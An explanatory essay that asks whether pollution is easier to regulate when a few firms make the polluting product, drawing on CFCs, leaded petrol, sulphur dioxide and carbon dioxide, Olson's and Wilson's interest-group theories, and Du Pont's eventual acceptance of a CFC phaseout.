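# Concentrated producers, diffuse emitters and whether pollution can be regulated

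## What does it mean for pollution to have few sources or many?

Since the 1970s, many governments have brought three large pollution problems under legal control: damage to the ozone layer, lead in petrol, and acid rain. Progress on climate change has been slower. One common explanation is that a few companies or plants caused the first three problems, so a government could deal with them one by one, which it cannot do with the billions of people who burn fuel. In this argument, *concentrated producers* are a small number of firms that make most of a harmful product or of an input it needs. *Diffuse emitters* are a very large number of people or firms, each releasing a small share of a pollutant.

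Pieter Winsemius, a former environment minister of the Netherlands, gave the explanation in a 1988 magazine cover story on global warming (later quoted by its author in the political scientist Roger Pielke's newsletter). Only 38 companies in the world made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. "You can put them all in one room; you can talk to them," Winsemius said. Nobody could do that with all the world's utilities and industries, which produced carbon dioxide.

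Later versions tend to mix the number of firms with other differences. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that CFCs were a small part of the world economy as well as the product of a few countries. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) attributes the mild opposition to CFC rules to the industry's small size and the availability of substitutes. Jehn (2026) stresses that CFCs were one chemical among many for the companies that made them, whereas a fossil fuel company has almost nothing else to sell. These may all be good points, but the size of an industry is different from the number of firms in it, and an industry of four firms can be larger than one of ten thousand.

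Four cases carry most of the argument:

- **CFCs** served as refrigerants, spray-can propellants, solvents and foam-blowing gases. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them.
- **Tetraethyl lead** is an additive that stops petrol from igniting too early in the engine. Refiners began adding it in the 1920s, and the lead left through the exhaust.
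- **Sulphur dioxide** forms when power plants burn coal that contains sulphur, and it is a main cause of acid rain. A US programme has capped power plants' emissions since 1995.
- **Carbon dioxide** comes from burning any fossil fuel, and matters more to the climate in the long run than any other gas that people emit.

### Makers, releasers, users and payers

"Few" can describe the firms that make a product, the people who release the pollutant, the people who use the product, or the people who end up paying for a rule. For CFCs, these four groups differ greatly in size.

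Few companies made CFCs. In a Federal Register (1987) notice on carrying out the Montreal Protocol, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted seven US firms that had made the listed chemicals in 1986. The list covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used to put out fires. Canada had two CFC makers in 1987, according to the consultants Stevenson Kellogg Ernst & Whinney (1988). Grundmann notes that five firms in four countries dominated world output.

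CFCs had many users. About 10,000 US firms bought them directly from the makers, and EPA's cost study divided the firms' uses into 82 applications, from supermarket freezers to hospital sterilisers. Car air conditioning alone accounted for about a quarter of all CFCs. Households used CFCs too, and the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* mentions the family station wagon alongside the lorries that carry vegetables across the country.

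This same crowd released most of the gas. CFCs escaped when somebody emptied a spray can, when a garage vented an air conditioner before refilling it, or when a cooling machine leaked. The large chillers that cool buildings are only one class of such equipment, and ACHR News' *Chiller conversions take a dip* puts the number running on CFCs in the early 1990s at about 80,000.

Lead in petrol also came from a few producers and was released by many emitters. Four US companies made all the lead additives on the domestic market in 1974, and 154 refiners bought them, according to *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (1984), a Second Circuit appeals court ruling on how the makers set their prices. The four companies had six production sites, which the FTC's *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al.* (1983) lists by town. Car owners then released the lead by driving. Between 1930 and 1976,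 90% of US petrol contained it, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005).

Sulphur dioxide is different because it is an unintended by-product of burning coal that contains sulphur. Its sources are few at the point of emission. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* reports 263 generating units at 110 plants in the first phase in 1995, and more than 2,000 units from 2000, when smaller ones were added.

The counts in the table are for the United States unless a cell lists another place. Cells without a number describe the group in words.

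| Case | Who makes the product | Who uses it | Who releases the pollutant | Who pays for a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 7 firms, 1986 (Federal Register, 1987); 2 in Canada, 1987 (Stevenson Kellogg Ernst & Whinney, 1988); 38 worldwide, 1988 (Pielke) | About 10,000 direct business buyers, 1987 (Federal Register, 1987); households | Foam plants, garages, owners of equipment, including about 80,000 chillers, early 1990s (ACHR News) | Business buyers and households |
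| Lead in petrol | 4 firms, 1974 (Second Circuit, 1984) | 154 refiners, 1984 (Second Circuit, 1984); motorists | Motorists, burning petrol that was 90% leaded, 1930–1976 (Kovarik, 2005) | Refiners and motorists |
| Sulphur dioxide | Coal mines, which supply the sulphur with the coal | Power companies; electricity customers | 263 units at 110 plants, 1995; over 2,000 units, 2000 (EPA) | Power companies, their customers, some mines |
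| Carbon dioxide | Coal, oil and gas producers | Almost every firm and household | Power plants, factories, vehicles and homes in every country | Fuel buyers and fuel producers |

The usual claim about pollution with few sources conflates having few producers with having few emitters. CFCs and lead had few producers but a vast number of emitters, while sulphur dioxide had few emitters. American cars in 1970 emitted lead and carbon dioxide from the same exhaust pipes, but lead proved easier to regulate, so diffuse emission alone does not make a pollutant hard to regulate.

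### Measuring concentration

Counting firms is a crude way to measure concentration. Winsemius spoke of 38 CFC makers and Grundmann of five dominant ones, and both can be right if the other 33 were small.

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. It runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the *equivalent number of equal firms*, which is how many firms of identical size would produce the same score.

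In an invented market, five firms have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of sales. The squares of these shares are 1,600, 900, 225, 100 and 25, which add up to an HHI of 2,850. Dividing 10,000 by 2,850 gives about 3.5, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.5 firms of equal size. If fifty firms with 0.1% each replace the smallest firm, the number of firms rises from 5 to 54, but the HHI falls only to 2,825.5 and the equivalent number is still about 3.5.

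According to the Second Circuit's ruling, Du Pont had 38.4% of the lead additive market in 1974, Ethyl 33.5%, PPG 16.2% and Nalco 11.8%. The same calculation gives an HHI of about 3,000, equivalent to 3.3 firms of equal size. Before 1948 Ethyl was the only US maker, so the HHI was 10,000, its maximum.

Measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. In the mid-1970s Du Pont had more than half of US capacity for making CFCs but a little under a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Based on capacity shares, Du Pont alone put the US concentration index above 2,500, but it contributed at most 625 to the world index.

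Which number to use depends on the question. An inspector has to visit all 54 firms in the invented market, including the fifty that sell hardly anything, so the plain count better reflects how much work enforcement takes. A minister who wants to know whose opposition could defeat a bill will care more about the three or four large firms.

### Where the duty falls, and who pays

The *point of regulation* is the stage in the chain from manufacture to use where the law imposes a duty. *Upstream* means nearer to the raw input and its makers, and *downstream* means nearer to the final user. A government can often choose where to regulate. For instance, it could limit carbon dioxide by placing a duty on mines and wells, on power plants, or on drivers.

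The United States has tried regulating CFCs both downstream, where they are used, and upstream, where they are produced. In 1978 EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFC propellants from all but essential spray cans. That use fell by about 95% in the United States, but use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing, and by 1987 total production exceeded its pre-1974 level. The UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) shows a similar pattern for the most common refrigerant. Reported sales for aerosols fell from 237,000 tonnes in 1976 to 117,000 in 1986, while total sales fell only from 411,000 to 398,000.

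EPA's 1987 proposal shifted the duty to makers and importers. Each would receive a tradable quota based on its 1986 activity, and users would need no permit. This design closes the gap left by the spray-can ban, since chemicals that nobody makes or imports cannot leak. By the time of a Federal Register (1995) notice, the system worked much this way, and companies used allowances whenever they produced or imported the chemicals.

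Pollution is sometimes better regulated where it is emitted than upstream, where the fuel is produced. Coal varies in sulphur content, and a plant can clean its flue gas, so the tonnage a mine sells is a poor guide to the pollution from burning it. The acid rain programme instead requires each generating unit to hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits.

The CFC makers named in the law would not necessarily bear its cost. *Cost incidence* describes who ends up paying for a rule once prices have adjusted. EPA expected its quotas to make CFCs scarce and raise their price. It forecast that this would transfer between $2.0 billion and $5.7 billion from buyers to makers from 1989 to 2000. The real cost of cutting CFC use over those years, in new equipment and more expensive materials, came to between $0.7 billion and $1.9 billion. The seven firms subject to the quotas therefore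 stood to gain from them. EPA was concerned enough to ask for comments on a fee or an auction, either of which would have sent much of the gain to the Treasury.

There were many buyers, and the burden on each could be small. EPA's long-run ceiling for the price rise was $5.48 a kilogram, so a machine that holds one kilogram would cost at most $5.48 more. Maxwell and Briscoe also note that CFCs were a small percentage of the cost of a new refrigerator.

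The costs were different for machines already in use. *The High Cost of Cool*, Lieberman's study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, estimated that the full US phaseout would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning, including $28 billion to $42 billion for vehicle air conditioners. EPA estimated the cost of a cut of one half, while Lieberman estimated the cost of a complete phaseout with much replacement of equipment, so neither estimate refutes the other. In both estimates, buyers and owners pay.

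### Two claims in one

People who say that concentrated producers are easier to regulate may mean that a few sources are cheaper to find, measure and punish (the *administrative claim*) or that a rule on a few sources is easier to pass (the *political claim*).

EPA's reasoning in 1987 is direct evidence for the administrative claim. The agency proposed to regulate makers and importers largely because there were probably no more than 15 to 20 of them. It argued that controls on particular uses would be burdensome because "many thousands of small firms" were involved. Even giving quotas to the direct buyers would have required about 10,000 accounts, at least 500 times as many as for makers and importers.

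With so few accounts, EPA could watch each one closely. It leaned towards requiring daily production records from every plant, which it could check against purchases of raw materials and the temperature and pressure in the reactor. It would check importers against customs papers. Every kilogram over quota would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $25,000. EPA still had to find all the firms, and it published its demand for 1986 data as a formal rule because letters to the firms it knew of might have missed others.

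All of this was a plan written by the agency that would carry it out. It is good evidence about paperwork but much weaker evidence about cheating, because only the later record of compliance and smuggling can show how much cheating took place.

Whether a legislature will pass the rule is a separate question. Winsemius's remark about one room suggests one reason it might, which is that a government can bargain with a few firms. Another is that few voters work for those firms, and the many who pay may never notice a few extra dollars on the price of a refrigerator. But a few firms can also bargain with each other, and each has a great deal to lose and can afford lobbyists. The theories of the economist Mancur Olson and the political scientist James Q. Wilson give reasons to expect such firms to be formidable opponents.

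The two claims therefore have to be tested separately. Testing the administrative claim would mean comparing monitoring costs and evasion rates under rules that apply at different points in the chain. Testing the political claim means comparing how soon and how strictly governments acted on pollutants with few makers and with many. This is harder, because CFCs differed from fossil fuels in much besides the number of makers. Lead shows that having few makers can make a pollutant easier to regulate without leading governments to act soon. For half a century American regulators would have had between one and four companies to inspect, yet for most of that time nine tenths of the country's petrol contained those companies' product.

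## What do theories of interest groups predict when few firms pay and everyone benefits?

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups usually fail to organise in pursuit of a common interest, even when every member would gain and all of them agree on what they want, and that small groups do much better. Until the 1960s, many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. If Olson was right, four companies that make a lead additive have a political advantage over the millions of people who breathe the exhaust.

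### Who pays for a shared benefit

Olson's argument is about *collective goods*, benefits that reach every member of a group whether or not that member helped pay for them. The defeat of a costly bill is a collective good for an industry, and cleaner air is one for everyone else. Each member would like to have the good and let the others pay, which economists call *free riding*.

Suppose that a good is worth V to the whole group and costs C to obtain. A member who receives a fraction F of the group's benefit gains F × V. That member comes out ahead by paying the whole bill alone if

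F × V > C

which is the same as F > C ÷ V. For example, someone who owns half of the taxable property in a county gets half of the savings from a property tax cut. This owner would gain from paying for the entire campaign as long as it cost less than half of the total savings.

Even then, the group gets less of the good than would be best for it. A member who receives a quarter of the benefit stops spending when the last dollar brings the group $4, because only $1 of that goes to the member. The group would gain from further spending until the last dollar brought in only $1. The smaller members benefit from whatever the largest one has bought and have no reason to add to it, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

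He sorted groups into three kinds:

- A *privileged group* has at least one member who gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. It will probably get the good, even without any organisation.
- An *intermediate group* has no such member, but it is small enough for the others to notice when one of them stops paying. It may or may not get the good, and the members have to coordinate in some way.
- A *latent group* is so large that no member's payment makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. It will not act unless somebody gives its members a separate reason to contribute.

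Large groups also cost more to organise. Somebody has to find the members, bargain with them over who pays what, and hire staff before any lobbying can start.

### Five firms against 200 million people

An invented example shows how a group with less at stake in total can win. Five firms make a polluting product. A proposed rule would cost each firm $40 million and benefit 200 million people by $5 each. A lobbying campaign for or against the rule costs $10 million. For simplicity, each dollar up to that amount adds equally to the campaign's chance of success.

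| | Five firms | 200 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Total at stake | $200 million | $1 billion |
| One member's stake | $40 million | $5 |
| One member's share of the total (F) | 1/5 | 1/200,000,000 |
| Cost of a campaign as a share of the total (C ÷ V) | 1/20 | 1/100 |
| Expected return to a member from each dollar that member spends | $4 | $0.0000005 |

The firms are a privileged group because any one of them could pay the full $10 million, save $40 million and come out $30 million ahead. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2 million.

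The public could raise the same $10 million if everybody gave five cents, and each person would get back a hundred times as much. But no one person's five cents affects the result, so a person who cares only about the money keeps it. Raising the money from fewer people is not much easier. Two million people would each have to give up their entire $5 benefit, before counting the cost of finding and asking them. The legislature therefore hears almost only from the firms, and it may reject a rule whose benefits are five times its costs.

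If the same $200 million loss were split equally among 2,000 firms instead of five, each would lose $100,000, and none would spend $10 million to prevent that. Even if each contributed everything it stood to save, it would take a hundred firms to raise the $10 million. On this logic, a rule on many small producers should be easier to pass than a rule on a few large ones, which is the opposite of the usual explanation for the success of the ozone treaty.

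The distribution of losses among the firms matters as well as their number. If five firms each stood to lose $40 million and the campaign cost $50 million, none would pay for it alone, and they would have to agree on how to share the bill. But if one firm stood to lose $120 million and the other four $20 million each, the firm with the largest loss would pay for the campaign by itself.

Firms that compete fiercely for customers can still cooperate in politics. Olson points out that an agreement to keep prices high usually needs every firm in the industry, since a single holdout can expand its sales at the others' expense. A lobbying campaign can succeed without every firm, and even firms that would like fewer competitors have no reason to want fewer allies when they lobby.

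### How large groups organise, and how well small ones do

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson explains this by *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that individuals receive depending on whether they contribute. A union may make membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association offered its members help with malpractice suits, medical journals and technical conferences. Olson saw its political power as a by-product of these services, because members paid for things they could get only by joining, and the association could spend some of the money on lobbying.

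Selective incentives are hardest to find for the groups with the most members. Olson's economics dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) notes that no major country has an organisation to which most of its consumers or most of its taxpayers belong. Trade associations, by contrast, have few members and can also offer incentives such as credit references and market statistics.

Much of Olson's evidence that small groups are effective came from counts of organisations. In a congressional index of lobbying in the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of all trade associations, a few members paid nearly half of the costs, as one would expect if the largest firms pay for the rest. These figures show that industries with few firms organise readily, but not that they win more often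 or that five firms do better than fifty.

Statistical studies of this question have given mixed results. Kevin Grier, Michael Munger and Brian Roberts compared the campaign contributions of American industries from 1978 to 1986 and found that contributions rose with industry concentration up to a point and then fell. Other researchers have found little or no relationship. The fall at high concentration is hard to interpret, because a dominant firm may need to spend less to get politicians' attention. Contributions are also an indirect test of the political claim, which is about which rules pass rather than how much effort industries make.

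Studies of environmental decisions come closer to measuring results. In *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, Oates and Portney (2001) describe how researchers commonly estimate how far a series of regulatory decisions can be explained by lobbying, contributions, the pollutant's toxicity and the cost of control. They conclude that interest groups influence environmental policy, but that the benefits and costs to society often matter too. This is evidence against the simplest reading of Olson, which implies that benefits to an unorganised public count for nothing. The finding does not settle whether concentrated industries get weaker rules than fragmented ones.

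Olson thought business power had limits. A single industry is powerful in its own affairs because it is usually the only organised group involved. Business as a whole, however, is a latent group. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics, about half of it from 5% of its members, and still failed to stop measures it opposed. Particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general lost fights over welfare programmes and progressive taxation. An industry's advantage may therefore shrink once its pollution becomes a national issue and other organised groups join in.

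### Is it really the size of the group?

The political scientist Russell Hardin pointed out that "latent" and "large" are different properties. Olson defined a latent group as one in which nobody's contribution makes a noticeable difference. Even a small group can be latent if every member's stake is tiny compared with the cost, and a large one can fail to be latent if a few members have a great deal at stake.

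The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver went further and argued that a group's size can help it act when the good it wants doesn't cost much more as more people share it. A campaign for a clean air law, for example, costs about the same whether it benefits two million people or 200 million. The larger group is more likely to include some people who care enough, and are rich enough, to pay for it.

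In the invented example, suppose that one person in ten million would value the rule at more than $10 million. A country of 200 million would have about 20 such people, and any one of them could pay for the campaign. A town of 100,000 would probably have none. Olson had accepted in a footnote that it was logically possible for a large group to get a little of a very cheap good in this way, but he thought it too rare to matter. Yet wealthy donors and foundations pay for environmental campaigns, so the exception may be important for pollution.

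The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged a different part of the theory. She studied people who share fishing grounds, forests and irrigation systems, and found many who had written their own rules and policed each other for generations. Olson's isolated, self-interested individuals would have needed outside inducements to do this, but the people Ostrom studied could talk, build trust and notice cheating. Her evidence is therefore a better guide to farmers who share a canal, or to five firms whose managers meet regularly at a trade association, than to 200 million strangers.

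These criticisms weaken the claim that the public cannot organise. They do little to weaken the claim that a few firms can.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Wilson approached the same problem by looking at policies rather than groups. In *Political Organizations* (1973), he proposed classifying policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many. He later sent students to study how regulatory agencies worked, partly to test the theory that industries control the agencies that regulate them. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he developed his classification more fully in the last chapter of the resulting 1980 book.

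The names in the table come from that chapter, as listed in *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982). The descriptions draw mainly on Wilson's earlier writing, as summarised in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980).

| Type | Who pays | Who benefits | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Many | Few | An industry quietly obtains protection from competition |
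| Entrepreneurial politics | Few | Many | Politicians attack a visible wrongdoer and have little reason to compromise |
| Interest-group politics | Few | Few | Two organised sides bargain, and keep trying to change the terms |
| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | Small groups have little reason to fight, so disagreement is mostly about what government should do |

Olson's theory explains client politics well. A sugar tariff, for example, may earn each large grower millions and cost each consumer a few dollars. In entrepreneurial politics, a few firms pay and the benefits are spread widely, so the theory predicts that the firms will block the law.

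Wilson knew that well-organised producers sometimes fail to block regulation, as when Congress passed car safety laws in the 1960s over manufacturers' objections. He argued that major new policies usually follow a change in public opinion, which organised groups can rarely bring about by themselves. A dramatic event, unusual leadership or press coverage may persuade people that something they had regarded as a private matter is the government's business.

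This type of politics takes its name from the *policy entrepreneur*, someone such as a legislator, official or private campaigner who invests time and reputation in a cause on behalf of people who have not organised. Wilson's example was Ralph Nader, the lawyer who campaigned against unsafe cars. An entrepreneur can use a scandal or crisis to put opponents on the defensive and tie the proposal to values such as health, which few politicians want to oppose. Wilson also stressed the role of sympathetic third parties, such as journalists, congressional staff and activists, who spread the entrepreneur's message and can monitor the agency after the law passes.

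Legislators have much to gain and little to lose by joining the campaign. As Gustavsson recounts, Wilson expected their bills to focus on an evil, preferably one linked to a named company or victim. A compromise would weaken the moral appeal that holds the bill's supporters together. This helps explain how powerful firms can end up subject to strict laws, because the campaign succeeds by refusing the kind of bargain that such firms are good at striking. Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* similarly argues that scandals can mobilise opinion the public already holds and so overcome the collective action problem.

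Opponents of a policy can try again after it is adopted. Wilson expected amending an existing policy to follow a different pattern from adopting a new one. Once the crisis has passed, the public has less reason to pay attention, while the firms still have to deal with the agency every week.

### Where the four pollution cases belong

Rules on CFCs and lead look entrepreneurial, since the law or its effects fell on a handful of manufacturers and nearly everyone benefited. Sulphur dioxide rules also put costs on a limited number of power companies and mines, but producers of different kinds of coal can take opposite sides, which adds some interest-group politics. Limits on carbon dioxide are majoritarian or entrepreneurial depending on whether one thinks of the billions of people who buy fuel or the companies that sell it.

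These placements are less certain than they seem because they depend on who ultimately pays. EPA forecast that the CFC quotas would leave the manufacturers better off at their customers' expense, which is client politics if we classify the rule by who bears its costs. But the expected reduction in damage to the ozone layer would benefit everyone and belongs in a different row of the table, so a single rule can fit two types at once.

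Gustavsson raises the further difficulty that costs and benefits have to be measured against a baseline. Suppose a government cuts the top rate of income tax from 65% to 60%. Compared with the existing law, the cut benefits a few people at the expense of many. Compared with having no income tax, those few are still paying. Likewise, giving factories five more years to meet a pollution limit benefits them compared with the current law, but still burdens them compared with having no law.

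Sometimes nobody knows in advance who will pay. The legal scholar Peter Schuck made this objection in a review of Wilson's book, and DeLong calls the question crucial. A chemical company may not know whether a substitute will work, how much it will cost or which firm will sell it. Firms' expectations while a bill is debated may then affect its politics more than the costs they end up bearing.

### Why are there any environmental laws?

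Together, the two theories predict that concentrated producers will be the hardest to regulate. A pollution law usually imposes large costs on a few firms, which can organise, and gives small benefits to a great many people, who mostly cannot. Schroeder's *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* quotes the legal scholar Richard Revesz, who observed that the logic of collective action makes it difficult to explain why the United States has any federal environmental regulation.

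Between 1969 and 1973 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, major amendments to the laws on air and water pollution, and the Endangered Species Act. The air and water laws imposed large costs on industry. Olson published a second edition of his book during this period, and Schroeder notes that its new postscript did not mention the legislation being passed in nearby Washington.

One explanation is that people acted out of a sense of duty rather than self-interest, and so did not first work out what they stood to gain. The legal scholar Daniel Farber described these years as a "republican moment", in which large numbers of citizens took part in politics and argued in moral terms about the common good. About 20 million people are thought to have joined the first Earth Day in 1970.

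Schroeder argues that self-interest could also explain the laws, because large groups have votes. He cites a model by the economists Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger in which politicians need votes, interest groups can offer only campaign money, and voters can offer only their votes. In the model, if voters know how a policy affects them, money cannot move a politician away from what the constituency wants. This condition is hard to meet, since a person with $5 at stake has little reason to study a bill's details. Publicity can make it easier to meet by letting people learn the effects with almost no effort.

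Voting seems to raise the free-rider problem again. A standard formula from the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gives a person's reward for voting as

R = pb − c + d

Here p is the chance that this one vote decides the election, b is what the voter would gain if the preferred candidate won, c is the time and effort of going to vote, and d is the satisfaction of voting itself. Since p is tiny in a national election, pb is almost nothing for a person with $5 at stake. But tens of millions of people vote anyway, and once they are at the polling station, choosing the candidate with the better environmental record takes no extra effort. A politician can therefore win votes by promising clean air to people who have never joined or funded an interest group.

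Politicians seem to have noticed this opportunity. Membership of seven national conservation groups rose from 124,000 in 1960 to 819,000 in 1969. In one survey, 15% of people said they would probably not vote for a candidate whose environmental views they disagreed with. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who hoped to run against him, competed to be seen as the leading supporter of environmental laws. Schroeder suggests that if four times as many people voted on the issue as belonged to the groups, they would have made up 5% to 7% of the electorate. The multiplier is a guess, but even a much smaller bloc could decide a close election.

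Neither account fully explains why the laws survived. *Environmental Legislation and the Problem of Collective Action* treats their durability as beyond serious question, though what produced them is still in dispute. Public anger can get a law passed, but something else has to protect it when the anger fades. Part of the answer may be that environmental groups had by then become permanent organisations with paid staff and members. Repeal also has to get through the legislature, so the same hurdles that once helped industry block regulation later make it harder to remove.

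### Why did the industries fail to stop them?

Votes help explain how the public could win, but a full explanation also has to show why the industries lacked the power to stop the laws, and Schroeder concedes that his account does not.

In the economist Gary Becker's 1983 model, groups compete by putting pressure on the government, and a group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its rivals. A group that organises badly can still win if the other side organises worse or has much less at stake. In the invented example, to raise $10 million the firms need to spend an amount equal to 5% of their potential losses, while the public needs to spend only 1% of its potential gains. The public can therefore match the firms even if it is a fifth as good at turning its interests into pressure.

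This gives policies with large net benefits an advantage, because the winners can put more resources into lobbying than the losers. Oates and Portney explain that Becker found competition between groups can make policy more efficient, whereas Olson's theory might suggest that the smaller group wins regardless. In a later model by Toke Aidt, the government values both political contributions and social welfare, and lobbying can lead it to an efficient level of pollution. That result requires interest groups to faithfully represent the people they speak for. It no longer follows if most of the people harmed by pollution belong to no group, as Olson would expect.

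Becker's model also suggests why the timing of a law can be hard to predict from the number of producers. Lead additives always had few makers, but pressure to regulate them could increase as evidence of harm grew or the public came to value clean air more. Schroeder points out that the median American family's income rose from $27,384 to $37,485 in the 1960s, in 1996 dollars, and that people tend to want a cleaner environment as they grow richer.

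Some firms may also not have wanted to stop the rules. Olson's calculation depends on how much a firm expects to lose, and some firms may expect to gain. In a 1975 paper that Oates and Portney discuss, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock showed that limits on pollution can raise existing companies' profits if the limits also keep new companies out. A rule that is stricter for new plants than for old ones may have this effect. Some scholars argue that industry pressed for federal standards in the 1970 air pollution law to prevent the states from passing stricter and less uniform ones.

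Having few firms can help a rule pass, because a company that would gain enough from the rule can pay for the campaign alone, just as it could have paid for a campaign against it. This may be partly why Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support a phaseout after years of resisting limits.

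## Why did a few CFC manufacturers end up accepting a phaseout?

Five firms in four countries dominated the world's output of CFCs. The theories of Olson and Wilson suggest that such a small group should have been able to protect its product, and for about twelve years it largely did. In 1986 Du Pont, which had about a quarter of the world's capacity and half of America's, publicly backed an international limit. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

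CFCs cost a lot to ship relative to their price, as Maxwell and Briscoe explain, so companies built plants near large markets and competed mostly within their own region. This made the US market even more concentrated than the world market. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), Du Pont had 45.9% of US sales rights based on 1986 figures, Allied-Signal 24.4%, Pennwalt 12.6%, Kaiser Chemical 9.1% and a fifth domestic maker 4.4%. Eight importers shared the remaining 3.6%. The HHI was 2,958, equivalent to about 3.4 firms of equal size. (EPA's count of seven US makers also took in the halons.)

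### Twelve years of resistance

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone in the stratosphere. In response, Du Pont and other manufacturers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research over several years through the chemical industry's trade association. Du Pont urged Congress and the regulatory agencies to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

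A joint research fund is the kind of collective good that a few large firms can easily pay for. It was also a risk for the CFC manufacturers, since the research could produce evidence against their product.

The industry lost the argument over spray cans largely because its customers abandoned CFCs. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFC propellants, and others followed, which put up to a quarter of Du Pont's CFC business at risk. Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, describes how consumers stopped buying aerosols and flooded Congress with letters, although Congress passed neither of the two bills before it. The market was already shrinking by the time federal agencies banned most CFC propellants in 1978. Shoppers could not choose the gas in a refrigerator as easily as they could switch deodorants.

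The manufacturers did better in the next dispute, which was over these other uses. According to a 1981 article in the magazine *Regulation*, the National Academy of Sciences estimated in late 1979 that emissions at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, plus or minus 11.5 percentage points. EPA responded in October 1980 with a plan to freeze emissions from everything other than aerosols. Du Pont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC makers and users, to oppose the plan. EPA never finished the rule, and in 1983 it told Congress that it had no immediate plans to regulate CFCs further.

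It is hard to say how much of this the Alliance caused. Maxwell and Briscoe think the industry hardly needed a lobby by then. The public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans, new Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimated ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. Besides the five producers, the Alliance also included many companies that used CFCs but didn't make them. The episode fits Olson's claim that a few large firms organise easily, but it is weak evidence that their organisation decided the result.

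The stalemate also ended most of the work on substitutes. The political scientist Robert Falkner reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that Du Pont spent about $70 million on this research in the late 1970s. Its chemists found several candidates, but each was too toxic or too expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs remained cheap and legal. Du Pont therefore stopped funding the programme.

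The Natural Resources Defense Council, a small environmental organisation, got regulation moving again by suing EPA in 1984. It argued that the agency's 1980 plan amounted to a finding that CFCs were dangerous, so the Clean Air Act obliged EPA to regulate them. The settlement required EPA to propose rules by May 1987, a deadline later extended to December, or explain why it would not. This is close to Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, with the council as the entrepreneur.

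### What changed in 1986

By the mid-1980s CFCs were a poor business for Du Pont. The aerosol ban had left American manufacturers with more plants than they needed, and competition had kept inflation-adjusted prices flat for more than a decade. European companies, whose governments had rejected a ban, went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. Du Pont had learned that a rule in one country could shift sales to foreign competitors.

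In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Researchers still disagreed about its cause, but the idea of a hole alarmed the public more than a slow average decline had. By 1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

That June, two Du Pont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence using the industry's own production figures. By then, growth in other uses had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. In almost every scenario they tested, continued growth led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise further, and senior managers agreed. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, also believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted.

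Even a cap at current production would have large effects in a growing market. A company designing a new line of air conditioners would be reluctant to depend on a chemical whose supply could not grow. Du Pont understood that a cap would push customers towards substitutes and eventually lead to a phaseout.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this prospect was attractive. The substitutes would probably sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. Making them would require difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, which would keep most competitors out. Du Pont would replace a discounted bulk chemical with several specialised ones that had higher margins. But no one would buy them until governments restricted the cheaper product.

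A hypothetical example shows how both sides of this market could accept the change. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs. A substitute at five to ten times the price adds $4 to $9 to the refrigerator maker's costs, which is less than 2% of the refrigerator's price. If the chemical company sells only 40% as much at five times the price, its revenue doubles. Its profit might rise by less, because the substitute also costs more to make.

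Du Pont also risked little of its revenue by accepting a phaseout. Falkner notes that CFCs brought in only 2% of the company's revenue in 1987. At Hoechst, the largest German producer, the share was about 0.5%.

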